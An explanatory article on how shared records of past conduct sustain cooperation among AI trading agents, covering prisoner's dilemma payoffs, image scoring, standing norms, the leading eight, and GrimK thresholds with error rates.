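# Cooperation among AI agents through shared records of past conduct, and the effect of forged or partial records

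## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and why agents need records

Indirect reciprocity is a way to sustain cooperation among agents that seldom meet the same partner twice. Each agent looks up how its partner has treated others and cooperates only if that record is good, so an agent that cheats one partner is refused by the next. Biologists and economists developed the theory to explain why people, and perhaps some animals, help others they do not expect to meet again. The theory applies equally to software agents that deal with one another on behalf of different owners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among agents built on large language models, lists agent-to-agent commerce as one setting where such agents are making steady progress.

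Most of the theory uses one small game, the prisoner's dilemma.

### A single round

Two agents each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde and colleagues used these payoffs (the row agent's comes first in each cell):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

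The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates these numbers with a story. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each decides whether to give their cap to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both give, each ends with 2. If only Rose gives, Bill has two caps worth 3 together and she has nothing. If neither gives, each stays at 1. The game is the same for two trading agents when one decides whether to send a payment and the other whether to send a data file.

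An agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Game theorists therefore say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two agents that both reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone.

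Language models easily find the dominant action. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in four one-round games of this general kind, including the prisoner's dilemma. Five of the six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected nearly always. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Because the models were following instructions, their defection is not evidence of ill will, but a designer who wants such agents to cooperate has to change the payoff for cooperating.

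To compare dilemmas with different payoffs, theorists put them on a common scale. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, so that T > R > P > S. Subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual cooperation is now worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and two numbers describe everything else. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, define them as

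g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both equal 1 in the example.

The values of g and l are equal because the example is a donation game, in which an agent can give up c so that its partner gains a larger benefit b. Two donors get b − c each, two non-donors get 0, a lone donor gets −c and its partner gets b. Putting these payoffs into the formulas gives g = l = c/(b − c). In the example, each agent starts with 1, and cooperating means giving up 1 so that the partner gains 2. Both g and l are therefore 1/(2 − 1) = 1.

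In many other dilemmas, l exceeds g, meaning that defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. For example, if a joint job succeeds only when two agents both contribute, an agent that contributes alone does badly. Clark and colleagues call this case strategic complementarity. They regard the donation game, which most earlier work used, as a special case on the boundary between strategic complementarity and its opposite. Which of these two cases a game falls into matters a good deal when agents can see only a partner's own past actions.

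### Two agents that meet again

Repetition can give agents a reason to cooperate, because a partner can respond to a defection in a later round. It does not help if both agents know which round is the last. No one can respond to a defection in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People in experiments do not behave this way in long games of known length, except near the end, but the argument holds for agents that carry the reasoning back to the first round and expect their partner to do the same.

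The usual remedy is to leave the end uncertain. After every round, the game continues with a fixed probability, δ. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which makes the expected number of rounds 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. However long the game has lasted, the agents can expect an average of four more rounds after the current one, so they never reach a round they know is the last.

Two simple strategies show how this supports direct reciprocity, in which an agent conditions its action on how this same partner treated it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did in the round before. Grim trigger also begins by cooperating, but after a single defection by the partner it defects for good. Suppose an agent meets each of them and defects once, in round 2:

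| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat's action | C | C | D | C | C |
| Agent's payoff | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grim trigger's action | C | C | D | D | D |
| Agent's payoff | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steady cooperation would have earned the agent 10 over these five rounds. With the lapse, it earns 9 against tit-for-tat and only 5 against grim trigger. If the agent also defected once grim trigger started defecting, it would earn 1 in each remaining round, for a total of 8, which is still less than 10.

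How large must δ be for the threat to work? On the common scale, an agent that always cooperates with grim trigger can expect 1 per round, or 1/(1 − δ) in all. If it defects at once it gets 1 + g now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Every round looks the same to the agent, so delaying defection does not change the comparison. With g = 1 the condition is δ ≥ 0.5, which the example's δ of 0.8 satisfies. In the original payoffs, the expected total is 2 × 5 = 10 from cooperation and 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 from defection. For any donation game the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b, so the weight on the future must be at least the ratio of the cost of helping to the benefit.

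Under tit-for-tat, an agent can also defect once and then restore cooperation by cooperating while the other agent retaliates. It gains g in the first round and loses 1 + l in the next, so deterring this also requires δ ≥ g/(1 + l). In the example, this threshold is again 0.5.

Neither strategy guarantees cooperation. Both agents defecting in every round, whatever happens, is also an equilibrium at any δ, since neither can gain by deviating alone. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 3 and 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any steady rate of such errors below one half lowers the pair's long-run average payoff to that of two agents choosing at random, which here is 1.5 a round instead of 2. With δ at 0.8, the retaliator would do better to let the mistake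 pass, which is worth 10 from then on, than to start the alternation, which is worth about 8.3. Grim trigger's threat is credible, since defecting is the best reply to a partner that will defect forever, but one error ends cooperation for good. Later strategies therefore forgive some defections, and agents that judge strangers by their records face a similar question of how many to forgive.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and had every program play every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63, and tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defected first, answered defection at once, and returned to cooperation when its partner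 did, and because its pattern of play was easy for other programs to recognize.

Tit-for-tat's success may not generalise as far as its fame suggests. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, designed to escape cycles of retaliation, won about 31%, so a different program might have won the original tournament by chance. The researchers also found that the original field of entrants was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. In a tournament of the mid-2000s that closely followed Axelrod's set-up, with 50 new entries, tit-for-tat came fourteenth. The more general finding that successful programs tend to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive still holds.

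Two agents can cooperate without remembering much of their history. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) found that some strategies that react only to the partner's last few actions can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, even if the partner uses a strategy with a longer memory. But every strategy of direct reciprocity needs the same two agents to keep meeting, whether its memory is short, like tit-for-tat's, or unlimited, like grim trigger's.

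### Many agents that rarely meet twice

Now suppose each agent is matched every round with a random partner from 100 others. The continuation probability is still 0.8, but it now applies to an agent staying in the market rather than to a pair staying together. An agent that defects can still expect four more rounds, but only one in a hundred of those will be with the partner it cheated, or 0.04 meetings on average. In each such meeting it loses 1, the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting therefore gains it 1 immediately, against an expected later loss of 0.04. Grim trigger between separate pairs would deter defection only if the pool of possible partners shrank to four.

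As long as the other agents in such a market keep cooperating with strangers, a persistent defector collects 3 from nearly every new partner. Over an expected five rounds it earns close to 15, compared with 10 for an agent that always cooperates. The others then have a strong incentive to defect too, and the market returns to the outcome of the one-round game.

Trading agents may find themselves in this position. A buying agent that works for one owner may deal with a different seller on every errand. A seller that takes its payment and delivers nothing risks little retaliation from that buyer, and the next buyer cannot know what happened.

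Agents need a record of a partner's past actions that they can look up. A record consists of entries, for instance that seller A failed to deliver to buyer B on Tuesday. If B keeps that entry to itself, it supports only direct reciprocity, such as B refusing to deal with A again. If buyer C can read it too, the entry belongs to a shared record, and C can refuse to deal with A even though A never harmed C. C's refusal is indirect reciprocity, where an agent conditions its action on how its partner treated others. The next section shows how much more this deters than B's refusal alone.

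Reputation is the judgement, good or bad, that an agent draws from a record, and two agents can judge the same record differently. Suppose A's record shows ten trades and two defections. C may tolerate two defections and judge A good, while D tolerates none and judges A bad, so they disagree about whether to trade with A.

Records also differ in depth. A first-order record lists only the agent's own actions, such as "A cooperated, cooperated, defected." A higher-order record also shows whom the agent acted towards and what those partners had done, such as "A defected on B, and B had defected on its last three partners." This matters because the scheme asks agents to defect on partners with bad records, and only the higher-order record shows that A's defection was justified. With first-order records, an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation, a problem that Okada (2020),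 in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls the scoring dilemma.

However, each added level of depth requires more information. To judge A's defection on B, a reader must know how B treated its partners, and to judge B's actions it must know how those partners had behaved earlier, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many societies have that much information. A software log could perhaps hold it, but an agent would still have to interpret it, and according to Tewolde and colleagues, researchers have not reached a consensus on whether a summary of the past should include higher-order information.

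Systems of this kind can vary in what the record holds, how agents respond to it, and whether it is complete and true. A record may list only actions or include their full context. Agents may shun a partner after one recorded defection or only after several, and either permanently or for a time. The record is partial if the entry about Tuesday's sale is missing, whether because nobody reported the sale, because the log keeps only the most recent trades, or because A deleted the entry. The entry may also be false. B may have mistaken a late delivery for a missing one, or B may have reported A despite knowing the goods had arrived, in which case the entry is forged.

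## How a shared record makes punishment general

Suppose seller A fails to deliver to buyer B on Tuesday, and B enters the failure in a shared record. On Wednesday C looks A up, finds the entry and defects. D does the same on Thursday. A expects this and defects too, so it gets a payoff of 1 from each meeting instead of 2.

For a shared record to make punishment general, someone has to write the entry, and later partners have to read it and be willing to act on it. With the simplest records, willingness is the hardest of these conditions to meet, even though each agent is already tempted to defect.

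### One punisher or many

Suppose N agents pair off at random every round, and only B punishes A. In any round A meets B with probability 1/(N − 1). On the common scale, each of those meetings costs A 1. A can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, so if B stays in the market as long as A does, B's refusal costs A an expected δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)). Cheating gains A g at once. Cooperation therefore pays only if

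δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ g.

In the running example this becomes 4/(N − 1) ≥ 1, which holds only up to N = 5. If every agent reads the record and defects on A, A loses 1 in each later round whoever it meets. The number of agents drops out of the condition:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

This is equivalent to δ ≥ g/(1 + g), the condition for two agents that meet every round. A has the same incentives in a market of strangers who share a record as with one permanent partner. The table compares the expected later loss with an immediate gain of 1.

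| Agents in the market | Later loss if only the victim punishes | Later loss if everyone punishes | Lowest δ at which the victim alone can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 1,001 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.999 |

With the original point values, an agent in a group of 101 that cheats once and then cooperates can expect 10.96 points if only its victim remembers, compared with 10 for steady cooperation. With a shared record, it can expect 7.

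Only some of the agents need to read records. Suppose a share s of them do, and the rest cooperate with anyone. Once A has a mark against it, it has no reputation left to protect, so it defects against everyone and gets 1 from each reader and 3 from each of the others. Its expected total is 3 + 4(3 − 2s), or 15 − 8s, which falls to 10 when s reaches five eighths. But when hardly any agents cheat, lookups rarely turn up a defection, and if they take time or effort, each agent would rather leave them to the others.

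### Cooperation without any record

Small groups can sustain cooperation without a record through what economists call contagion, a strategy Michihiro Kandori described in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). Each agent cooperates until one of its own meetings ends in anything other than mutual cooperation, then defects on everyone from then on. After A cheats B, both of them defect on their next partners, who defect on theirs, and the number of defectors can double every round until A meets partners who defect.

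If the whole group stays together for as long as the game lasts, contagion can sustain cooperation among about ten agents in the running example, up from five. A defector in a group of ten can expect 9.87 points, slightly less than the 10 it would get from cooperating. In a group of twelve it can expect 10.12, so it does better by defecting.

The weak point is that B may not want to start defecting on innocent partners. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, B has just seen the first defection and believes that at most one other agent has started defecting. By cooperating with its next partner, B would slow the breakdown and keep benefiting from the cooperation that remains. In the ten-agent example B still gains more by defecting, but Kandori's general proof has to assume that l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large compared with g and with the size of the group. As the group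 grows, the required l becomes implausibly large. A single mistaken defection also destroys cooperation for everyone.

Glenn Ellison found a milder version in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all return to cooperation. This amnesty weakens the punishment, but it also makes B more willing to carry it out. B's only reason to hold back was to slow the breakdown, and that matters less if the breakdown may soon end anyway. Pei's account of the proof shows that, for patient enough agents, the chance of an amnesty can be set so that nobody wants to defect first and everybody is willing to join in once someone has. The result holds for any g, any l and any finite group, and it still holds if agents make mistakes at a low rate.

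How patient the agents must be still depends on the size of the group. Contagion spreads only by contact, so five rounds after A cheats B, at most 64 agents are defecting. In a market of a million, A will almost certainly have left before it meets one of them. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, note that agents who see only their own meetings cannot sustain cooperation in an infinitely large population, or in a finite one that is large relative to their patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that large groups need communication to cooperate if they include a few "bad apples", agents committed to defecting, although groups made up entirely of rational agents do not.

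Kandori's paper also shows that a community can reach any outcome that benefits all its members if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. It is harder to determine what the labels must contain.

### What punishing does to the punisher's record

The best-known way to read a record is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) describes it as a rule under which an agent's score rises by one point each time it helps and falls by one each time it does not, and others help it if its score is good. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out that the rule penalises agents for doing what it prescribes. This problem, called the scoring dilemma, arises because the rule uses only a first-order record.

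On Wednesday, C has a clean record and faces A, which has cheated B. Suppose that everyone shuns an agent after one recorded defection. If C defects against A, it gets 1 now, but the defection goes on its record, so it also gets only 1 in each of the four later rounds it can expect, for a total of 5. If C cooperates, it gets 0 now and 2 in each later round, for a total of 8. C therefore cooperates, and D does the same for the same reason. A then goes unpunished for cheating B, so no agent has a reason to keep a clean record.

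For an agent to refrain from cheating, the value of a clean record, δ/(1 − δ), has to exceed g. For the same agent to be willing to punish, that value has to be lower than l. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, sets out this result from a 2010 paper by Satoru Takahashi, who studied a very large population in which each agent sees the full list of its partner's past actions. If agents cooperate only when both records are clean, each of them strictly prefers to follow the rule exactly when

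g/(1 + g) < δ < l/(1 + l).

In the running example, both ends of the range are 0.5, so no δ works. If cooperating with a defector leaves an agent with −1 instead of 0, then l is 2 and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.667. The example's δ of 0.8 is above this range, which means that agents care too much about the future to risk their records by punishing. Takahashi solved this problem with a method from Ellison. Agents treat odd and even rounds as two separate games, and a mark from an odd round counts only in odd rounds. The chance of reaching the next round of the same game is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is inside the range.

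The device cannot help when g is at least as large as l. Clark and colleagues proved that with first-order records the only strict equilibrium is then for everyone to defect always. (An equilibrium is strict if each agent would do worse by deviating.) A recorded defection brings an agent the same penalty whoever its partner was. If that penalty is enough to stop the agent from defecting on a cooperator to gain g, it is also enough to stop it from defecting on a defector to avoid losing l, so the agent cooperates with everyone. If the penalty is too small to stop it from defecting on a defector, the agent defects on cooperators as well. In both cases the agent acts the same whatever its partner's record, so a good record brings no benefit and defecting is always best. This result covers the donation game, where g equals l.

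Takahashi found equilibria with cooperation for any g and l, but they depend on agents being indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the running example, agents can always cooperate with a partner that cooperated in its last round and, with probability 0.625, refuse one that defected. Defecting gains 1 now. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 points, so the expected loss next round is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2, which is also 1. Because the gain and loss are equal, agents are willing to do whatever the scheme prescribes. The scheme needs only the latest entry in each record, and the δ it requires does not grow with the population, so first-order records can extend cooperation to populations of any size in this way.

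In their earlier paper, Clark and colleagues object that image scoring gives no one in such an equilibrium a positive reason to treat good and bad partners differently, so even slight effort or expense in looking up a record would lead agents to ignore it. According to Celiktemur's notes, if a batch of agents defects by mistake, cooperation recovers when g is below l and dies out when g is above l. When the two are equal, as in the running example, cooperation stays at the lower level that the mistakes caused. When l is sufficiently larger than g, first-order records can support more stable arrangements, including tolerant trigger strategies that overlook a few recorded defections.

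### Records that excuse justified defection

The obvious fix is to stop counting C's defection on A as a bad act. Under a rule called standing, an agent is in good standing if it cooperated, or if it defected on a partner in bad standing. A stricter rule, stern judging, also puts an agent in bad standing for cooperating with a partner in bad standing. In the table, C again has a clean record and meets A, and other agents shun an agent from its first bad mark on.

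| Rule for judging C | What the judge needs besides C's action | C's total if it defects on A | C's total if it cooperates with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every defection counts | Nothing | 5 | 8 |
| Standing | A's standing | 9 | 8 |
| Stern judging | A's standing | 9 | 4 |
| Only defection on a cooperator counts | A's action in the same meeting | 9 | 8 |

Under the standing rule, C gains 1 by punishing and keeps its good reputation. According to *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, Panchanathan and Boyd showed that when agents make errors, a population that uses standing can resist invasion by other strategies, but a population of image scorers cannot.

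The drawback is that every higher-order record needs a chain of information about earlier partners. If a platform stores one current label per agent, it can update C's label from only C's action and A's label, without anyone reading A's history. But the accuracy of A's label still depends on all the earlier updates behind it.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation. In their model, an agent's new reputation depends on its action and on the current reputations of the agent and its partner. This makes eight cases, and a rule can judge each one good or bad, so there are 256 ways of judging. An agent's choice whether to cooperate can depend on both reputations, which gives 16 ways of acting and 4,096 combinations of judging and acting. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of these combinations sustained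 cooperation and resisted both unconditional defectors and rare agents that acted by any other rule. They did so even with some errors in action and reporting, and even when the recipient gained only slightly more than the helper gave up.

These "leading eight" agree on five of the eight judgements and differ on the other three, as *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) sets out:

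| Agent's current reputation | Partner's reputation | Judgement if the agent cooperates | Judgement if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

The bottom two rows contain the three free judgements, and two choices for each give the eight rules. Under the third row, an agent can defect without blame when it is justified. Under the second, a cheat can regain good standing by cooperating with a good partner and accepting that the partner will defect.

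This way back to a good reputation also determines how patient agents must be. If A cheats B, it gains 1. In the next round A cooperates while its partner defects, so A gets 0 instead of 2, and its reputation is good again. The expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, more than the gain. For any donation game the same calculation gives δ > c/b, much like the condition for grim trigger between two agents. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds a threshold of c/b for all eight rules. In its simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn each rule.

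*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) points out that all eight need the partner's reputation, and all but standing and stern judging also need the agent's own. The paper proposes a simpler rule that judges an agent by its action when its partner is good and leaves its reputation unchanged when the partner is bad. People seem to do roughly this. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) gave people everyday scenarios and found that they withheld judgement on justified defection, rating it neither good nor bad. They interpret this as a departure from theory, in which cooperation is stable only if people judge such defection good. The departure may be small, since an agent with a good record keeps it after justified defection under either rule.

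Clark and colleagues (2020) avoided the regress altogether by using records that show both actions in each of an agent's meetings and nothing about the partner's past. Defecting counts as bad unless the partner also defects. If agents follow the scheme, a partner with a bad record always defects, so its action in the meeting reveals what its record was. When agents stay for a long time and records contain few errors, these records can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, including those with g at or above l.

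They compare this with the rating systems of online marketplaces. eBay users rate a partner without knowing how that partner's earlier partners behaved, so the ratings resemble first-order records. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a partner left for others, which supplies some of the missing context.

A shared record can be as small as a single bit. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models agents that have two meetings, one when young with an old partner and one when old with a young partner. A young agent that defects on a cooperator gets a stigma, which only its next partner sees. Some agents are honest, meaning they cooperate with anyone who has no stigma and defect on anyone who has one. The others pursue their own payoff. When a payoff-seeking young agent meets a stigmatized partner, it expects defection and defects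 in return. Punishing the partner this way does not lower its payoff, and it gets no stigma because the partner did not cooperate.

A one-bit record leaves a gap because the rule depends on what the partner did in the meeting, not on what it had done before. If a stigmatized agent cooperates while its partner punishes it, the punisher gets a stigma. In the running example, the cheat would lose 1 point by cooperating, and the punisher would lose a record worth 4 points. The cheat gains nothing, but an agent that wanted to hurt its punishers could do this. The leading eight avoid the problem because under them the judgment of the punisher depends on the cheat's reputation.

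Trading agents may be able to avoid the issue by declining to trade. Clark and colleagues considered a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent can also walk away. Suppose that if either agent declines, both get 1, and the record lists refusals separately from defections. C then declines to deal with A, gets 1 and keeps its clean record, for the same total of 9. No agent gains by walking away from a cooperator, since it would get 1 instead of 2. A first-order record is now enough, even when g equals l. A buying agent that can read a seller's record before it commits any money already has this option.

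### Universal defection and collusion

Shared records, like repetition between two agents, do not guarantee cooperation. Pei (2025) notes in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone defects. In Li and Lukyanov's model, whether agents cooperate can depend on what they expect others to do, and either expectation proves correct if all agents share it. Suppose that defecting on a cooperator yields 3, mutual cooperation yields 1, and 60% of agents are honest. A young agent that cheats an honest partner gains 2 now, but its expected later loss is 3 times the probability that its next partner would have cooperated. If it expects only the honest agents to cooperate, that probability is 0.6 and the expected loss is 1.8, so it cheats. If it expects everyone to cooperate with unstigmatized partners, the expected loss is 3, so it cooperates.

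Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, paid people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. They found that information about a partner's past play may not by itself raise cooperation, and they estimated that some participants always defected.

Cooperation in these models is between the two agents who meet, and it may harm a third party. Suppose two selling agents compete for each customer, and each quotes either 10 or 6. The customer buys from the cheaper one, and the sellers split the sale if their quotes are equal. Each seller expects 5 if both quote 10, and 3 if both quote 6. If only one quotes 6, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping the price high. A shared record of past quotes lets sellers punish any seller that undercut a rival, even if they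 have never met it.

Price-fixing is in one respect easier to enforce than honest trade. Clark and colleagues show that price competition of this kind always has g below l, as in the example, where g is 0.5 and l is 1.5. For these values, their results imply that long-lived sellers with accurate records can keep prices high using only a list of what each seller has charged. Honest exchange, when it takes the form of a donation game, requires either the context of each defection or the option to walk away. A platform that publishes only agents' own actions could therefore help a cartel more than it helps buyers and sellers trust each other.

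## How many recorded defections should trigger punishment

In most of the examples so far, agents shun a partner after a single recorded defection. This rule is harsh if records contain errors. Suppose 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections, perhaps because a late delivery looked like a missing one. An honest seller then gets, on average, one false mark in 50 trades. If others shun it after one mark, it has only a 36% chance of still being in good standing after those 50 trades.

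Agents can tolerate a few marks instead. The threshold, K, is the number of recorded defections at which others stop cooperating with an agent.

| Threshold K | Chance that 50 cooperative acts produce fewer than K false marks | Defections an agent can commit before reaching K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0 |
| 2 | 74% | 1 |
| 3 | 92% | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 4 |

Raising the threshold K by one gives honest agents more protection against false marks, but it also lets every agent defect once more without punishment. An agent that uses these defections has less protection against false marks. Under K = 3, an agent that has cheated twice loses its good standing at the next false mark. Whether that risk deters cheating depends on how long agents stay and how many others are in good standing, so choosing K requires a model of the whole market.

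### The GrimK rule

Clark and colleagues built such a model in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. The market is very large, and agents meet in random pairs every round. After each round an agent stays with probability δ, and newcomers replace those who leave. An agent's record is its count of recorded defections, which starts at 0. Defecting always adds 1. Cooperating adds 1 with probability p, the false-mark rate, which covers both recording errors and failed attempts to cooperate.

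Two agents cooperate if each has fewer than K recorded defections. Otherwise both defect. Recorded defections never expire, so an agent that reaches K stays in bad standing as long as it is in the market. Clark and colleagues call this rule GrimK because it is grim trigger with some tolerance.

These are first-order records, so an honest agent that refuses a cheat gets a mark for it, and bad standing can spread. With the running example's δ of 0.8, a false-mark rate of 2% and K = 1, an agent in bad standing can expect four more meetings, and every partner in good standing that refuses it falls into bad standing too. Clark and colleagues calculate that the share of agents in good standing settles at about 25%, whatever it was at the start.

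With K = 2, an agent can refuse one bad partner and keep its good standing. The market then has three steady states, with 65%, 92% or 99% of agents in good standing. If everyone starts with a clean record, the market settles at 99%. If everyone starts in bad standing, newcomers gradually raise the share in good standing to 65%.

These figures assume that agents follow the rule. We can check whether they have an incentive to by comparing what agents earn in good and bad standing. If x is the share of agents in good standing, then on the common scale, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, an agent in good standing earns x per round on average and an agent in bad standing earns nothing.

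A newcomer has the most to gain from cheating, since it is furthest from the threshold. It gains g immediately. In return, it reaches K sooner, by the time an agent takes to collect one mark. That is 1/(1 − (1 − p)x) rounds on average, each worth x. This loss arises only if the agent stays long enough to reach K. In a steady market the chance of that is 1 − x, the same as the share of agents in bad standing. Finally, cooperating avoids the mark only with probability 1 − p. Multiplying these together, the newcomer cooperates if

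(1 − p)x(1 − x)/(1 − (1 − p)x) > g.

An agent with K − 1 marks has the opposite temptation. When it meets a partner in bad standing it should defect, but doing so costs it its own good standing. It could cooperate instead, lose l now and probably keep its record. The record goes on paying as long as the agent stays in the market, meets partners in good standing and avoids false marks. The chance of all three in a given round is r = δ(1 − p)x. The record is therefore worth r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r), and the agent is willing to punish only if

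r/(1 − r) < l, which rearranges to r < l/(1 + l).

Agents with counts in between are less tempted in either direction, so these two conditions cover everyone.

Clark and colleagues simulated a market with δ = 0.9, p = 10%, g = 0.4, l = 2.8 and K = 5. Their formulas give the following results for this and other thresholds:

| K | Agents in good standing | Newcomer's loss from cheating (must be above 0.4) | Value of the record at K − 1 marks (must be below 2.8) | Do agents follow the rule? |
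|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 23% | 0.20 | 0.23 | No |
| 3 | 37% | 0.31 | 0.43 | No |
| 4 | 55% | 0.44 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 5 | 90% | 0.43 | 2.69 | Yes |
| 6 | 98% | 0.14 | 3.89 | No |

K = 5 is the best threshold here, but cooperation collapses at K = 6. If K is 3 or less, so few agents are in good standing that good standing is worth little, and newcomers cheat. At K = 6, nearly everyone is in good standing, but newcomers cheat because they are unlikely ever to reach the threshold. Agents with five marks also stop punishing, because their records have become too valuable to lose.

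In the simulation, Clark and colleagues replaced 5% of the K = 5 population with agents that used K = 1. These stricter agents did well at first, because they defected on partners who were still cooperating. Their recorded defections then accumulated, their earnings fell and they died out. More lenient agents, which used K = 9, never earned more than the rest.

### Why cooperation under GrimK has a ceiling

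Now suppose that agents stay for a very long time and records contain hardly any errors. One would expect cooperation to become nearly universal, but it does not. The newcomer's condition simplifies to x > g. Because r is now almost equal to x, the condition for punishing becomes x < l/(1 + l). Some value of x can satisfy both only if

g < l/(1 + l).

Clark and colleagues prove that when g is below l/(1 + l), a suitable threshold K can bring the share of agents in good standing as close as one likes to l/(1 + l), but no higher. When g is above l/(1 + l), the share falls to zero.

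The share of agents in good standing has a ceiling because an agent with K − 1 marks must be willing to punish a cheat, even though one more mark would end its own good standing. If almost every partner were in good standing, a good record would bring benefits for so long that no such agent would give it up to punish. GrimK therefore needs a substantial number of agents in bad standing to keep a good record from becoming too valuable.

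Suppose an agent gets 8 for defecting against a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Then g = (8 − 7)/(7 − 5) = 0.5 and l = (5 − 0)/(7 − 5) = 2.5, so the condition holds, and at most l/(1 + l), or about 71%, of agents can be in good standing. Two agents cooperate only if both are in good standing, which at that maximum happens in about 51% of meetings. The average payoff is then about 6.0, roughly halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

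The running example fails the condition because g and l both equal 1, so x would have to be above 1 and below 0.5. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail by more. They make g equal to 1 and l equal to 0.5, so x would have to be above 1 and below one third. GrimK cannot work in any game where g is 1 or more, because l/(1 + l) is always below 1.

Thresholds can also be much higher than the first table suggests. If the payoffs are again 8, 7, 5 and 0, agents stay for 50 rounds on average, and the false-mark rate is 2%, the only threshold that allows any cooperation in the GrimK model is K = 19. At that threshold, either 61% or 72% of agents are in good standing. The table might suggest K = 3, which would leave only about 6% in good standing because agents collect most of their marks by punishing others.

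Even then, the outcome depends on how the market starts. With K = 19, the market has a third steady state in which practically everyone is in good standing, and a market that opens with clean records and follows the rule ends up there. But a newcomer there loses almost nothing by cheating, so agents would not keep following the rule. Clark and colleagues' theorem establishes that cooperative steady states exist, but not that a new market would reach one. Their K = 5 example avoids this problem because it has only one steady state.

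### What dates and partners' actions add

The 2021 journal version of *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* removes the ceiling for many games. Clark and colleagues divide the rounds into groups, as Takahashi did with odd and even rounds, but they use more than two. With N groups, a defection recorded in one round counts only in every Nth round after it. This requires records that show when each defection happened.

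Dates reduce how much an agent loses from a mark without requiring many agents to be in bad standing. Suppose agents in the last example split the rounds into 40 groups and shun a partner after one mark within a group. An agent can expect about 0.8 more rounds in the same group. If it loses cooperation in those rounds, it loses more than the 0.5 it gains by cheating, but less than the 2.5 it would lose by cooperating with a cheat. Bad standing also doesn't spread, because an agent in bad standing meets fewer than one more partner in that group on average. The GrimK formulas, applied to a single group, imply that 94% of agents are in good standing.

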